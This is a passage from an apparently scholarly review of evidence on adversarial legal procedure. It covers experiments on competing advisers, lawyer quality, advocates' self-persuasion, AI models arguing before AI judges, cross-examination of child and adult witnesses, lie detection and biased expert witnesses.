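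Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that the comparison was fair to European courts. In their account, lawyers on the Continent oppose each other, suggest most of the evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. Some of the inquisitorial conditions in the experiments included none of this, and Diamond and Zeisel called them "only parodies of the real world". They thought the best procedure might lie between the two extremes, but the experiments were not designed to find it.

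### A fact that one side is hiding

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, came closer to testing accuracy. They built disputes around a decisive hidden fact and examined whether the proceedings revealed it. Judge-led questioning did better when only one party held the fact, while adversarial procedure did better when the parties' information was correlated, so that what one knew gave clues to what the other knew.

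Suppose a dealer sells a car whose brakes he knows to be faulty. If the buyer has an old garage bill that mentions the brakes, she knows what to ask him, and a judge without the bill may not. Without such a clue, she doesn't know what to ask. It is less clear why a judge should then do better, since the judge starts out knowing no more than she does. But the result fits Milgrom and Roberts's model, which requires both parties to have access to the evidence.

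Block and Parker found in the same data that participants failed to draw inferences from silence. This failure matters most when only one side knows the fact, because the opponent can't reveal it.

In later experimental work, Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) found lower spending on litigation under the inquisitorial system than under the adversarial one, but also fewer settlements. They did not compare how accurately the two systems decided cases.

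### Advisers paid for right answers and for wrong ones

Boudreau and McCubbins ran the fullest test of what listeners can learn from opposed speakers. In their experiment, 324 students answered two-option maths problems from the SAT, the American college admissions test. The students had 60 seconds for each problem, won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a problem blank. A control group worked alone.

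Everyone else heard "a" or "b" from each of the two opposed advisers described earlier, both of whom had seen the answer. One adviser won 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. The other's payments were the reverse, and the listeners didn't know which adviser was which. The experimenters picked new advisers at random for each problem, so no adviser could build a reputation.

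In some conditions, an adviser who lied paid a penalty of $15, $5 or $1. In others, the experimenters checked the advisers' statements, either always or half the time, and silently replaced any false ones with the truth. In some of these conditions, an adviser caught lying also paid a fine of $1 or $2. In two other conditions, the advisers argued. Each could give up to three reasons, picking from a list of correct and incorrect ones or writing their own, and could answer the other's reasons. The listeners then read a transcript.

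The table shows estimated changes in percentage points. Changes in the advisers' honesty are relative to competition alone, and changes in the listeners' accuracy are relative to the control group. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Condition | Advisers telling the truth | Listeners answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14* |
| $15 penalty | +44 | +56 |
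| $5 penalty | +45 | +50 |
| $1 penalty | +41 | +51 |
| Checked half the time | +5* | +23 |
| Checked half the time, $1 fine | +41 | +46 |
| Checked half the time, $2 fine | +35 | +40 |
| Always checked | +22* | +54 |
| Always checked, $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| Always checked, $2 fine | all told the truth | +60 |
| Reasons, free | −11* | +44 |
| Reasons, $1 each | −5* | +43 |

The abstract says that competition induces enough truth-telling for jurors to improve their decisions, but the regressions give this weaker support. Competition alone raised listeners' earnings by less than 6 cents per problem, which was not statistically significant. It significantly increased the odds of a correct answer, although the interval around the 14-point estimate just includes zero. Once the analysis separated out the problems on which both advisers had told the truth, competition had no significant remaining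 effect on either measure.

Almost all the benefit therefore came from occasions when the adviser who was paid for wrong answers gave the right one anyway. When the two advisers agreed, listeners seem to have assumed that both were honest. They were usually right, since both advisers lied on the same problem only twice in this condition. On problems where both told the truth, listeners were 37 points more likely to be right. But this isn't a clean comparison, because the advisers chose when to lie and may have told the truth more often when they expected most listeners to find the answer anyway. The analysis does, however, control for the difficulty of the problem.

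This rule would be of little use to a trial judge, because when both parties agree about a fact, there is usually no dispute for her to decide. She needs help when they disagree, and in those cases competition alone gave the listeners no clear benefit, much as the cheap-talk models predict.

Penalties made a large difference, and small ones worked about as well as large ones. An adviser gained $1 for each listener whom a lie turned from the right answer to the wrong one. With the usual 11 listeners, a lie could gain at most $11, so a $15 penalty made lying unprofitable. A $1 penalty should have deterred much less, because fooling two listeners more than covered it. Yet the advisers' honesty did not differ significantly between the $1, $5 and $15 penalties. The listeners' results were also similar, except that their answers were significantly more accurate with the $15 penalty than with the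 $5 one.

Checking statements without a fine did not make the advisers significantly more honest, since a liar who was caught lost nothing. Listeners still did well when the experimenters checked everything, because they saw only true statements. When the experimenters checked half the time, a $1 fine raised the gain in accuracy from 23 points to 46.

Listeners who heard reasons did much better than the control group, even though the reasons did not make either adviser more honest. The adviser paid for right answers always told the truth and the one paid for wrong answers always lied, so listeners saw one "a" and one "b" every time and could not rely on the advisers agreeing. The experimenters assigned the two roles at random, so neither side had better arguers on average. Of all the conditions, this one provides the best evidence that an exchange of arguments can favour the truth even when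 one side always lies.

### Which listeners and which problems

A lay judge needs help most when the question is too hard for her. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) reanalysed the experiment, splitting the listeners at the median maths score and the problems by whether at least half the control group had solved them. They measured success by earnings, with a perfect score being 50 cents per problem.

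| Condition | Weaker listeners | Stronger listeners | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisers | $0.09 | $0.16 | $0.29 | $0.02 |
| Competition alone | $0.07 | $0.19 | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| Reasons, free | $0.27 | $0.34 | $0.45 | $0.12 |
| Reasons, $1 each | $0.24 | $0.35 | $0.41 | $0.12 |
| $1 penalty | $0.28 | $0.32 | $0.44 | $0.36 |
| $15 penalty | $0.35 | $0.36 | $0.53 | $0.40 |

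(The figures are estimates from a statistical model, which is why one of them exceeds 50 cents.)

With competing advice alone, the weaker listeners earned 7 cents per problem, slightly less than similar students who had no advice. They still did worse than the stronger listeners, but penalties nearly closed that gap. *Jurors are competent cue-takers* (Boudreau 2007) had argued from a related experiment that penalties for lying and the threat of verification can substitute for sophistication. A listener who knows that the speaker has good reason to be honest doesn't need to follow the mathematics.

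Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that the exchange of reasons also closed the gap between stronger and weaker listeners. Both groups benefited from hearing reasons, but the figures don't clearly show that the weaker listeners caught up. When reasons cost $1 each, stronger listeners earned 11 cents more than weaker ones, compared with 12 cents more under competition alone. Only the 12-cent gap was statistically significant, but the two gaps are nearly the same size.

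Reasons raised listeners' earnings a lot on easy problems, but on hard ones listeners who read them did no better than those who heard only "a" or "b". Penalties brought in about three times as much. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons given on hard problems were either too difficult for most listeners to follow or turned into accusations of lying. Even the "weaker" listeners had scores as high as the 87th percentile nationally, so a typical jury might find the same arguments harder.

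### How far maths problems stand in for trials

Boudreau and McCubbins acknowledge that maths problems don't look like jurors' decisions. They chose maths problems because the experimenter knows the right answer, a feature that Damaska had found missing from earlier research. They also argue that the two tasks are alike in the ways that matter, because jurors, too, come with some knowledge, are unsure of the answer, have little personally at stake and must decide questions that have a correct answer.

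The maths experiments probably make argument look more useful than it would be in court, because a good explanation of a maths problem lets the listener check the answer herself. A juror who has to decide who was driving a car can't check for herself, so she must decide whether to believe a witness who says he saw the driver. That witness may be honestly mistaken, whereas the advisers in the maths experiments knew the answer for certain, so every false statement they made was a lie.

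The penalties were also unusually reliable. The experimenters knew the truth, so in the plain penalty conditions they penalized every liar. Courts need trials because they can't identify every false statement. A more realistic condition, in which the experimenters checked half the statements and fined the liars, worked nearly as well. But even there they never mistook a true statement for a false one, and they had explained the rules to all participants and tested them with a quiz.

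Hearing that a claim was made in testimony may not make people much more likely to believe it. In *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, Nyhan (2010) asked a national sample of 514 Americans about policies such as private Social Security accounts. Some heard that White House officials had claimed in a press release that these accounts would earn more, and others that the officials had testified to it before Congress. Describing the claim as testimony had little effect on people's opinions, and it rarely mattered in his other experiments, some of which concerned testimony in court. This is consistent with the maths experiments, where penalties also changed what the speakers said. But it suggests that courts can't rely on the oath itself to make listeners trust a true statement.

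On the other hand, laboratory subjects make mistakes that have nothing to do with the procedure. In Boudreau's earlier experiment, the experimenter checked every statement from a single adviser, so it was always true by the time the listeners received it, yet they answered only 83% of the problems correctly. In another experiment, Lupia and McCubbins paid people to predict that a coin had landed heads, whether or not it had, and only 86% did so. Some people were bored, careless or curious to see what would happen. Such errors make every procedure look worse than it is, and they limit how accurate listeners in these experiments could become even with perfect information.

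## What happens when one side has the better advocate

In the maths experiments, neither side had better arguers on average. In court, one side often has the better advocate, because wealthy clients hire the lawyers with the best reputations. The effect is hard to measure because a lawyer who often wins may be skilled or may just choose strong cases.

### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) avoided this problem by using a rule in the Philadelphia courts. From April 1993, a clerk sent every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the public defender's office. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. The study covers 3,157 defendants from 1994 to 2005.

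Many defendants later changed lawyers, and those who did may have had unusual cases, so Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by the type of lawyer they were first assigned. Of those first assigned a private lawyer, 26.2% received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those first assigned a public defender. But by arraignment, only 59% of defendants first assigned a public defender still had one, and 16% of those first assigned a private lawyer had switched to a public defender. The initial assignment therefore changed the type of lawyer for about 44 in 100 defendants. Dividing the 6.7-point gap by 0.44 gives an effect of about 15 points on the chance of a life sentence.

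The table shows their preferred estimates, which also adjust for such things as the charges and the defendant's criminal record.

| Outcome | Average for defendants first assigned a private lawyer | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −4 points (not significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years |
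| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | +21 points |

In relative terms, public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. The evidence is weakest for murder convictions. Without the adjustments, the effect was only 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the adjusted estimate of 11 points is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

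Much of the effect probably arose outside the courtroom. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, which spared them murder convictions and life sentences. Public defenders also lost a smaller share of their trials, which could be because they argued better or because they chose stronger cases to try.

They were certainly better prepared. They worked in pairs on a salary, with investigators and a budget for expert witnesses. An appointed lawyer received a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial, however long it took. The median preparation time was 436 hours in federal cases that could have carried the death penalty but in which prosecutors did not seek it. For that many hours, the Philadelphia fee would come to less than $5 an hour. Poor preparation isn't limited to Philadelphia. In a study of felony cases in four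 Texas counties between 2018 and 2020, summarised in National Affairs, a substantial number of defence lawyers never opened the evidence that prosecutors had disclosed to them.

Nobody knows which of the Philadelphia defendants were guilty, so the study can't show which lawyers brought the courts closer to the truth. But if the 11-point estimate is right, at least 11 defendants in 100 would get a different result on the murder charge depending on their lawyer, and for each of them one of the two results must be wrong. The error rates with the two kinds of lawyer therefore add up to at least 11%. Those errors could be wrongful convictions with private lawyers, guilty people escaping a murder conviction with public defenders, or a mixture.

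Other studies with random assignment also found that the lawyer matters, though less than in Philadelphia. As Anderson and Heaton report, David Abrams and Albert Yoon studied a public defender's office in Nevada and found that each additional year of a lawyer's experience shortened sentences by 1.7%. Radha Iyengar found that federal public defenders obtained sentences 16% shorter than appointed private lawyers did, compared with 31% in Philadelphia. The Nevada and federal cases were much less serious, and appointed lawyers in federal courts were paid by the hour.

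Random assignment greatly affected the findings. Anderson and Heaton also analysed their data with the usual method, which compares defendants by the lawyer they ended up with and adjusts for observable differences. With that method, the effect on murder convictions disappeared and the effect on life sentences fell from 16 points to 5. Earlier studies that found little difference between lawyers may have missed a real one for the same reason.

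### Advocates come to believe in their side

People who argue for a side tend to start believing in it, even when they were assigned to it at random. Advocates for the false side may therefore be sincere, so a judge may not be able to correct for differences in skill by watching for sincerity.

In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020), 391 law students held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. Each group of three had a lawyer for the government, a lawyer for the defendant and a judge, assigned at random. In most semesters the students had 15 to 30 minutes to read the materials and 10 minutes to argue. Afterwards, more than 50% of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than 20% of the defendant's lawyers. The share among judges was in between.

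At least one group of lawyers must have been biased, although the experiment can't show which. In two semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they were now giving an opinion as "a neutral, sober observer", but this had no detectable effect. A more demanding exercise may work better. Spamann cites a 1997 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which writing down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating removed participants' bias.

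Experienced debaters also persuade themselves of the side they are assigned. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random and allow 15 minutes for preparation. The debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true and could win money for accuracy. Just before the debate, those arguing for the motion rated statements that favoured it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also thought it about 6 points more likely that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms.

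An hour of debate did not bring the two sides together. Afterwards, they were still about 5 points apart on the facts and 8 on the likely winner, although the debaters counted more arguments for the other side than they had before. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no significant difference. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts.

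Psychologists have tried to explain where the bias comes from. In *The Adversarial Mindset*, Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020) describe two related biases that appeared when they assigned people to adversarial roles. With *myside bias*, people take a self-serving view of the dispute and think well of themselves and badly of their opponent. With *otherside bias*, they assume that the opponent's view is distorted in the opposite direction. In a commentary on the paper, Temple Law School notes that trial lawyers sometimes use "trial psychosis" for the delusion that a case is a winner despite devastating evidence against it.

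Even people whose job is to investigate can develop the bias. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe an experiment by Simon and two colleagues in which participants investigated an alleged case of cheating for either the university or the student. Although told to be fair and objective, participants leaned toward their assigned side in their judgments and wanted it to win. Glöckner and Engel (2010), in an earlier paper with the same title, found that the bias continued after participants had left their roles and expected a substantial reward for correctly predicting a court's decision.

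Simon (2025), in *The Adversarial Bias*, counts advocates' tendency to persuade themselves of their own side among the harms of combative lawyering. For the judge, the main consequence is that an advocate's sincerity is a poor guide to the truth. The debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also received higher scores. This is only a correlation, but if belief makes an advocate more persuasive, self-persuasion removes one disadvantage of arguing for a falsehood. Because of self-persuasion, a court also can't rely on an advocate to notice that her side is wrong, even if she would be willing to admit it.

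### AI advocates before AI judges

An experimenter can have the same AI model argue both sides of a case many times. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used four AI models as advocates and 20 AI set-ups as judges. Each advocate wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both parties in 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, always from two different advocates. Each advocate was equally likely to argue for either party, so it would win about half the time if the judge ignored the arguments.

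Suttle and Lillis chose these appeals because they have no agreed right answer. At least one of the original judges had dissented in each, which they took as a sign that competent experts disagree. Their experiment therefore measures how much the advocate matters when the merits are disputed, but it can't show whether a strong advocate can win when the other side is right.

Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate, usually GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, usually GPT-4o, in 63% to over 90% of contests. The low end of the first range is only slightly above chance. A judge deciding at random would appear to let the stronger advocate win about 54% of the time, because the measure counts any departure from an even split, in either direction, and each judge saw about 100 contests per pair of advocates. Still, all the judges showed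 a statistically significant effect.

A judge that strong advocates rarely sway isn't necessarily a good judge. The 63% came from GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order in which it read the parties' arguments, it changed its decision in 58% of contests, slightly more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. In a separate trial, the judges first decided each case without arguments and then read an argument for the opposite result. GPT-5-nano switched sides 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched only 7% to 11% of the time, and it changed its decision in 11% of contests when the order was swapped. Gemini 3.1 Pro's predecessor had also given the strongest advocate a fairly small edge. Gemini seems to have held to its own view of the case, while GPT-5-nano mostly couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

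An advocate can be better at finding good points or at presenting them, and only the first gives the judge new information. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis had copies of the same model argue against each other and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups. It won 56% to 68% of the time with GPT-4o as the advocate and 51% to 59% with GPT-5.1, so better material helped the weaker model more.

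Substance explains part of an advocate's success, but probably not all of it. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of them. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. The AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o lowest but neither graduate did, so the AI judges seem to have responded to something the graduates didn't consider important.

### How much skill it takes to beat the truth

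None of these studies measures both the truth advantage and the effect of skill, but a simple model can show how the two might offset each other. Suppose the true side wins 70% of disputes when the advocates are equally good. Suppose also that the false side's advocate would beat the true side's advocate 71% of the time when neither side has the better case.

The model combines the two figures by converting each to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 70% chance is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85, and a 71% chance is 0.90. **The model assumes that truth and skill add on this scale.** The true side's log-odds are then 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05, or a 49% chance of winning. If the opponent's skill alone would win 90% of the time, the log-odds are 0.85 − 2.20 = −1.35, and the true side wins only 21% of the time.

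| How often skill alone would win | True side wins with the weaker advocate | True side wins with the stronger advocate | Judge is right if each situation is equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal skill) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 58% | 63% | 76% | 70% |
| 71% | 49% | 85% | 67% |
| 90% | 21% | 95% | 58% |

In this model, the true side is more likely to lose to a better advocate once skill alone would win more often than truth alone. The last column is less alarming because it assumes skill is spread at random, which puts the better advocate on the true side half the time. Under that assumption, even an advocate whose skill alone would win 71% of the time lowers the judge's accuracy by only 3 points. Accuracy falls much further when the side with the weaker case can usually afford the better advocate.

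The 71% and 90% come from the upper ends of Suttle and Lillis's ranges, and they may not carry over to disputes with a right answer. A skilled advocate may have less to work with when the facts are against her, so the model could exaggerate the danger. But an average win rate can understate skill when the judge leans toward one party. Suppose one party would have a 90% chance of winning each case if the advocates were equal. Under the same assumption, an advocate who would win 71% of balanced cases would win 96% with the favoured party and 21% with the other, or about 58% overall. Most of the AI judges significantly preferred one party in at least half of the cases.

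An experiment using questions with known answers could test whether the effects of truth and skill add. As in the study by Khan and colleagues, the advocates would swap sides and also face copies of themselves. If the true side wins 70% of contests between equal advocates and 85% of those in which it has the stronger advocate, the model predicts that it will win 49% when it has the weaker one. If it won 60% instead, skill would help a false case less than a true one, and if it won 35%, skill would help a false case more. The experiment would need several pairs of advocates, because the effects might add when differences in skill are small but not when they are large.

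## Cross-examination and the detection of lies

In the maths experiments, advisers told the truth much more often when a lie could cost them money. Courts threaten witnesses with perjury charges, but they rely mainly on cross-examination, questioning by the opposing side's lawyer. John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The U.S. Supreme Court cited his remark in *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981), where it held that cross-examination was enough to test doubtful eyewitness identifications.

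Cross-examination helps a jury detect lies only if it makes liars back down more often than honest witnesses. If, say, 60% of each group back down under questioning, a jury that sees a witness back down learns nothing about whether she was lying.

### Honest witnesses who change their answers

The psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station, so they knew what each child had done there. Six weeks later, an interviewer recorded the children's accounts and asked four yes-or-no questions. After another eight months, the children watched their recordings, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. If a child had said that he tried on handcuffs, for example, the interviewer suggested that someone had told him to say so.

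Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012) report in *Disorder in the courtroom?* that 85% of the children changed at least one answer and 33% changed every answer. They were as likely to change right answers as wrong ones, and their final accuracy was no better than chance. Nine- and ten-year-olds were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but they still changed 43% of their right answers and became considerably less accurate.

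Adults also change their accounts under cross-examination. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Four weeks later, a trainee barrister who knew which four points the client needed them to change cross-examined them. Seventy-three percent of the students changed at least one of those points, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26%.

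Witnesses can become less accurate when questioned again, even if they are more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. In an online experiment, 151 adults answered 20 plain questions about a filmed theft and got about 77% right. A few days later, they answered again, mostly in response to cross-examination-style questions. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and only 32% of their right ones. But they had started with many more right answers, so 724 right answers became wrong and 369 wrong answers became right. Accuracy fell to about 65%. At those rates of change, the second round would have improved accuracy only for witnesses who began with less than about 62% right, since 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.32) is 0.62.

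The style of questioning caused only part of that loss. Accuracy also fell, from 73% to 65%, in a control group of 30 adults who answered plain questions both times. In a similar comparison with children, however, accuracy fell several times as much after cross-examination as it did after the experimenters repeated the original questions.

In another experiment, someone who had been on the outing asked the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level. They seem to have gone along with the cross-examiner while still remembering the event correctly.

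### How the questions work

Open questions such as "What happened next?" tend to produce accurate answers, but legal textbooks warn cross-examiners against them because the witness may say something damaging. Lawyers instead ask leading questions, which suggest the desired answer, often with a tag such as "didn't you?" They also challenge the witness's honesty or memory, move between topics without warning and combine several questions in one.

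Complicated wording can mislead witnesses without their noticing. Zajac and colleagues describe an experiment in which more than 90% of children could tell whether they had understood a simple question. When children thought they had understood a question in "lawyerese", only 54% were right.

Negatives also confuse adults. Someone who remembers blue lockers and hears "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?" may answer "yes" to confirm the colour, though the experimenters count "no" as correct. In the online experiment and a larger follow-up, participants answered negative questions less accurately than plain ones. Those who added an explanation to their "yes" or "no" did better on the negative questions, which suggests that some wrong answers came from people who remembered correctly but mixed up "yes" and "no".

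Leading questions did not make the adults in either online experiment less accurate. But these participants typed their answers, without a lawyer pressing them, and had recalled the event only a few days earlier. A leading question may do more harm when a person in authority asks it and refuses to accept the first answer.

Witnesses in real trials also change their accounts. Zajac and colleagues report that 75% of the child complainants in one set of sexual abuse trials changed at least part of their testimony under cross-examination, and a later study found just as many changes among adults. Nobody knows how many of those changes corrected earlier errors.

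### Liars under the same questioning

Wigmore's claim has more support when the witness is lying. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, staged an event for 149 children aged about six to nine. They coached some to accuse a person of something they hadn't seen and others to deny something they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and received no coaching. Most of the coached children lied at first, and cross-examination drew the truth from them more effectively than a second round of ordinary questions. But it also led uncoached children to take back true accusations.

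*The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (Zajac, Irvine and colleagues, 2016) found that cross-examination made lying children more accurate and truthful children less accurate, by about the same amount. Their answers therefore did not reveal which children had been lying. All the children had played computer games with a parent. Parents coached half of them to say that two activities had taken place when they hadn't, while for the other half both had. Both experiments used coached children, who may give up a lie more easily than an adult with something at stake.

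Jurors may be able to tell whether a witness who changes an answer under cross-examination is correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure, but the evidence is mixed. In a 1988 experiment by Turtle and Wells, witnesses answered less accurately under cross-examination than under direct examination, yet mock jurors found recordings of the cross-examination more helpful for working out what had happened. In a more recent experiment, adults who watched children testify correctly identified liars and truth-tellers 49% of the time after direct examination and 52% after cross-examination, both close to chance.

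Mock jurors seem to make some allowance for unfair questioning. They convicted less often when a child withdrew an accusation under questions suited to her age, but the conviction rate did not fall significantly when she withdrew it under confusing questions.

### Judging honesty by watching

If liars looked different from honest people, cross-examination could help jurors detect lies by watching the witness, even when her answers were uninformative. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

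Suppose such people judge 100 liars and 100 honest witnesses. They will call 47 of the liars dishonest, but also 39 of the honest witnesses. So only 55% of the witnesses they call dishonest are lying, barely more than the 50% in the whole group. Professional experience doesn't seem to help. Another meta-analysis, covering 108 studies, found that police officers and judges did no better than students, and that confident judgments were no more accurate.

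People are poor at detecting lies mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave too much alike. People in many cultures believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous (Levine, 2018), but Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people rarely rely on the wrong signs in practice. Bond and DePaulo found that people look deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, as both innocent and guilty defendants are.

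Analysing the wording of statements more systematically hasn't solved the problem of detecting lies. Courts in many countries admit the results of Criterion-Based Content Analysis, which scores a statement for features such as specific detail and acknowledged lapses of memory. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, point out that a threshold that caught 95% of lies would also reject 75% of true statements. A threshold that rejected only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

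A simpler rule is to judge an account only by how detailed it is. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere and colleagues, 2023) reports nine experiments in which people who judged intuitively did no better than chance, while those who used this rule did consistently better. The improvement was modest. In two of the experiments, according to *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, people who considered only detail were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for people who considered several cues. But in *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, telling observers to look for detail reduced the share who recognised a liar from 43% to 23%.

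### Checking the story against records

Trial lawyers could fairly object that most of these experiments leave out the preparation lawyers do. A good cross-examiner arrives with phone records, invoices and earlier statements that contradict the testimony, rather than relying on the witness's manner or on trick questions.

The objection is strong when the lawyer has independent records. In *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, which combines 52 studies, liars contradicted the available evidence more than truth-tellers did, by 1.38 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen liar's account will fit the evidence worse than a randomly chosen truth-teller's about 84% of the time.

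Earlier statements by the same witness are much less useful. Liars were about as consistent from one statement to the next as truth-tellers, with a difference of only 0.05, or 51% on the same scale. Yet lawyers often attack a witness for changing her story, and mock jurors tend to conclude that an adult who changes her story wasn't telling the truth. Contradicting a reliable record is much better evidence of lying than contradicting oneself, although an honest witness can misremember and do either.

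It also matters when the questioner reveals the evidence. Suppose a camera recorded a suspect's car near a warehouse on the night of a theft. If a police officer begins with the recording, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for the trip. If she first asks for a full account of the evening and then asks whether he drove anywhere, he may say that he stayed at home. An innocent suspect who was visiting a friend nearby has less reason to hide the trip. The officer then reveals the recording, preferably in stages, and asks the suspect to explain any contradiction.

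In *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually. They caution that small studies may have inflated some of the effects. Brennen and Magnussen still think the best general advice available is to let suspects give a free account first and then disclose the evidence late and gradually.

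This method suits police interviews better than trials. Prosecutors generally have to disclose their evidence before trial, so a guilty defendant can fit his story to it. Some cases also have few records to check. Fogliati and Bussey note that physical evidence is rare in allegations of child sexual abuse.

Preparation can also make cross-examination more misleading, because the lawyer's file includes the client's version of events. Henry, Crane and colleagues (2021), in *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children*, recruited six barristers with an average of 15 years' experience in criminal law. The barristers read transcripts of the children's earlier interviews and a statement from the supposed thief that was false on seven points. They then questioned 176 children about a minor theft staged some 11 months earlier, choosing their own wording, and 94% of the children accepted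 at least one false point. The sessions averaged under nine minutes, and the barristers could press each point no more than four times, so a real cross-examination might have changed more answers.

### Reforms for vulnerable witnesses

In the same experiment, 33 of the children had the help of a Registered Intermediary, a professional who assists communication with vulnerable witnesses in England and Wales. The intermediaries assessed each child, advised the barristers on wording and interrupted when a question was unsuitable. These children agreed with false suggestions in 5% of their responses, compared with 11% to 13% in the other groups. Tag questions fell to 4% of the barristers' questions, from between 19% and 28%.

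The intermediaries had also helped with the children's first interviews, so their help during cross-examination may not explain all of the improvement, although Henry and colleagues adjusted for how much the children had recalled earlier. The experiment tested only resistance to falsehoods, so it can't show whether an intermediary would help a lying child keep up the lie.

England and Wales have also introduced hearings before a child's cross-examination at which the judge can restrict the questions. The court then records the cross-examination before the trial. Henry and colleagues report that lawyers in cases with these measures asked fewer suggestive questions and used simpler language. Those evaluations examined the questions and did not measure whether the answers were accurate.

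Relying on judges to step in during the trial has worked less well. In a survey that Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne cite, more than 87% of judges said they monitored questions to make sure children understood them. But in 26 New Zealand trial transcripts, nobody intervened to protect a child from unsuitable questions. Training lawyers has also largely failed, perhaps because some confuse witnesses on purpose.

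Preparing the children themselves looks more promising. In one experiment, children aged five to ten spent about 20 minutes practising answering cross-examination-style questions on an unrelated topic and receiving feedback. They later changed fewer of their correct answers than unprepared children, and were no less willing to correct their mistakes. Just warning children that the questions would be difficult did not have this effect. The benefit of practice faded with time, and even the prepared children became less accurate under cross-examination.

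## Opposing expert witnesses

Most witnesses describe what they saw or heard. Expert witnesses interpret evidence that jurors couldn't evaluate on their own, such as a fingerprint or a defendant's mental state. In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets them testify if their specialised knowledge would help the fact-finder. Each side usually chooses and pays its own experts. The law still generally presumes that they will be impartial, as Neal (2016) notes in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*

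### The same files for both sides

Experts in real cases tend to reach conclusions that favour whoever hired them. Being hired may change their opinions, but lawyers may also look for experts who already agree with them. To rule out the second explanation, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, assigned the experts to sides.

Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tests that courts use to assess sex offenders. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits, and the Static-99 estimates the risk of reoffending. In return, the experts agreed to come back and score case files for $100 each. Three weeks later, 108 returned. A lawyer gave them a 15-minute talk, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. They then all scored the same files from real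 cases. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, only four guessed that the consulting job was fake.

On the PCL-R, which runs from 0 to 40, the prosecution's experts scored each of the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. The largest difference in the experiment, for one offender, was 0.85 standard deviations. If both sides' scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score that offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time.

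A jury usually hears one expert from each side, so the researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher on the PCL-R. Measurement error alone should produce such a gap in less than 3% of pairs. The bias was smaller on the Static-99, which relies less on the expert's judgment.

Psychologists call this drift in experts' opinions toward the side that hired them *adversarial allegiance*. A judge who knew its size could correct for it, as the judge in Emons and Fluet's model corrects for exaggeration. But the experiment had no neutral group, so we can't tell from it how much of the three-point gap came from each side.

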